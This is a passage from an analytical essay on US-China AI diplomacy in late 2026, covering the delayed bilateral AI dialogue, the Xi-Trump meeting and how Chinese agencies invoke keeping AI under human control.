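Officials were slow to provide details of the promised November session. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao Ning when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend, and Mao suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, according to Beijing Daily. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported on 11 November that the two sides would use the dialogue to share testing methods and set up direct alerts for serious incidents. Six days later, the talks were still due and nobody had announced who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

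Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate more closely against the security risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xi was putting this demand directly to an American president, but he had already made it in 2023. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his appeal with Trump's opposition to worldwide rules.

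The next day Trump said the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails" but gave little detail. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That covers much more than the 2024 statement in Lima, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the claim comes from an American official, and jacquesthibs found that China's short account of the meeting added little.

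The session that the two governments had promised was separate from the leaders' meeting. On 24 November, Caixin still gave November as the date for the next round, in a caption to Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Abiri suggested that the countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. It is still unclear whether officials held the promised session before the end of the month. A delay would be weak evidence of Chinese motives, since either government could have caused it.

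### Mixed motives and different agencies

Different parts of the Chinese state have different reasons to talk about control. According to Lee, the Ministry of State Security and the CAC favour control, while the state planning commission and the industry ministry favour speed. Local officials also gain from building data centres and showing that people use AI. The scientists and institutions concerned with frontier risk form a smaller group, which Lee thinks has much less authority than the agencies on either side.

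Lee admits that this map is imperfect. The industry ministry helped issue rules on labelling AI content, and the CAC supervises the committee behind the Framework. CAICT, which answers to the industry ministry, promotes the industry but also tests models for dangerous behaviour. The Foreign Ministry's own aim is to win support abroad, and the Commerce Ministry's is to manage trade and technology.

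The events of September look less contradictory with these roles in mind. In doing their jobs, a spy chief warned about foreign enemies, a standards committee warned about unreliable models, and a diplomat objected to American terms. A foreign analyst's answer to whether China fears loss of control would depend on which of the three they took as the Chinese position.

The demand that AI always remain under human control is useful partly because all of these agencies can support it. Scientists can take it to mean that researchers must be able to shut a model down, and censors that the state must be able to supervise the model's output. Diplomats can propose it to foreign governments without agreeing to tests or inspections. A more precise definition would probably lose some of that support.

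One person can also have mixed motives, and those motives can change. Sheehan wrote in 2024 that concern about AI safety had risen in Beijing but was still tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. An official may first repeat a warning because it is useful in a negotiation, then have to answer for it at home. Once Xi had named loss of control, ministries had a reason to show that they were acting on it, whatever they privately thought. Three months later, the Commerce Ministry cited loss of control to justify export controls, and a ministry that wanted to require tests for self-replication could cite it too.
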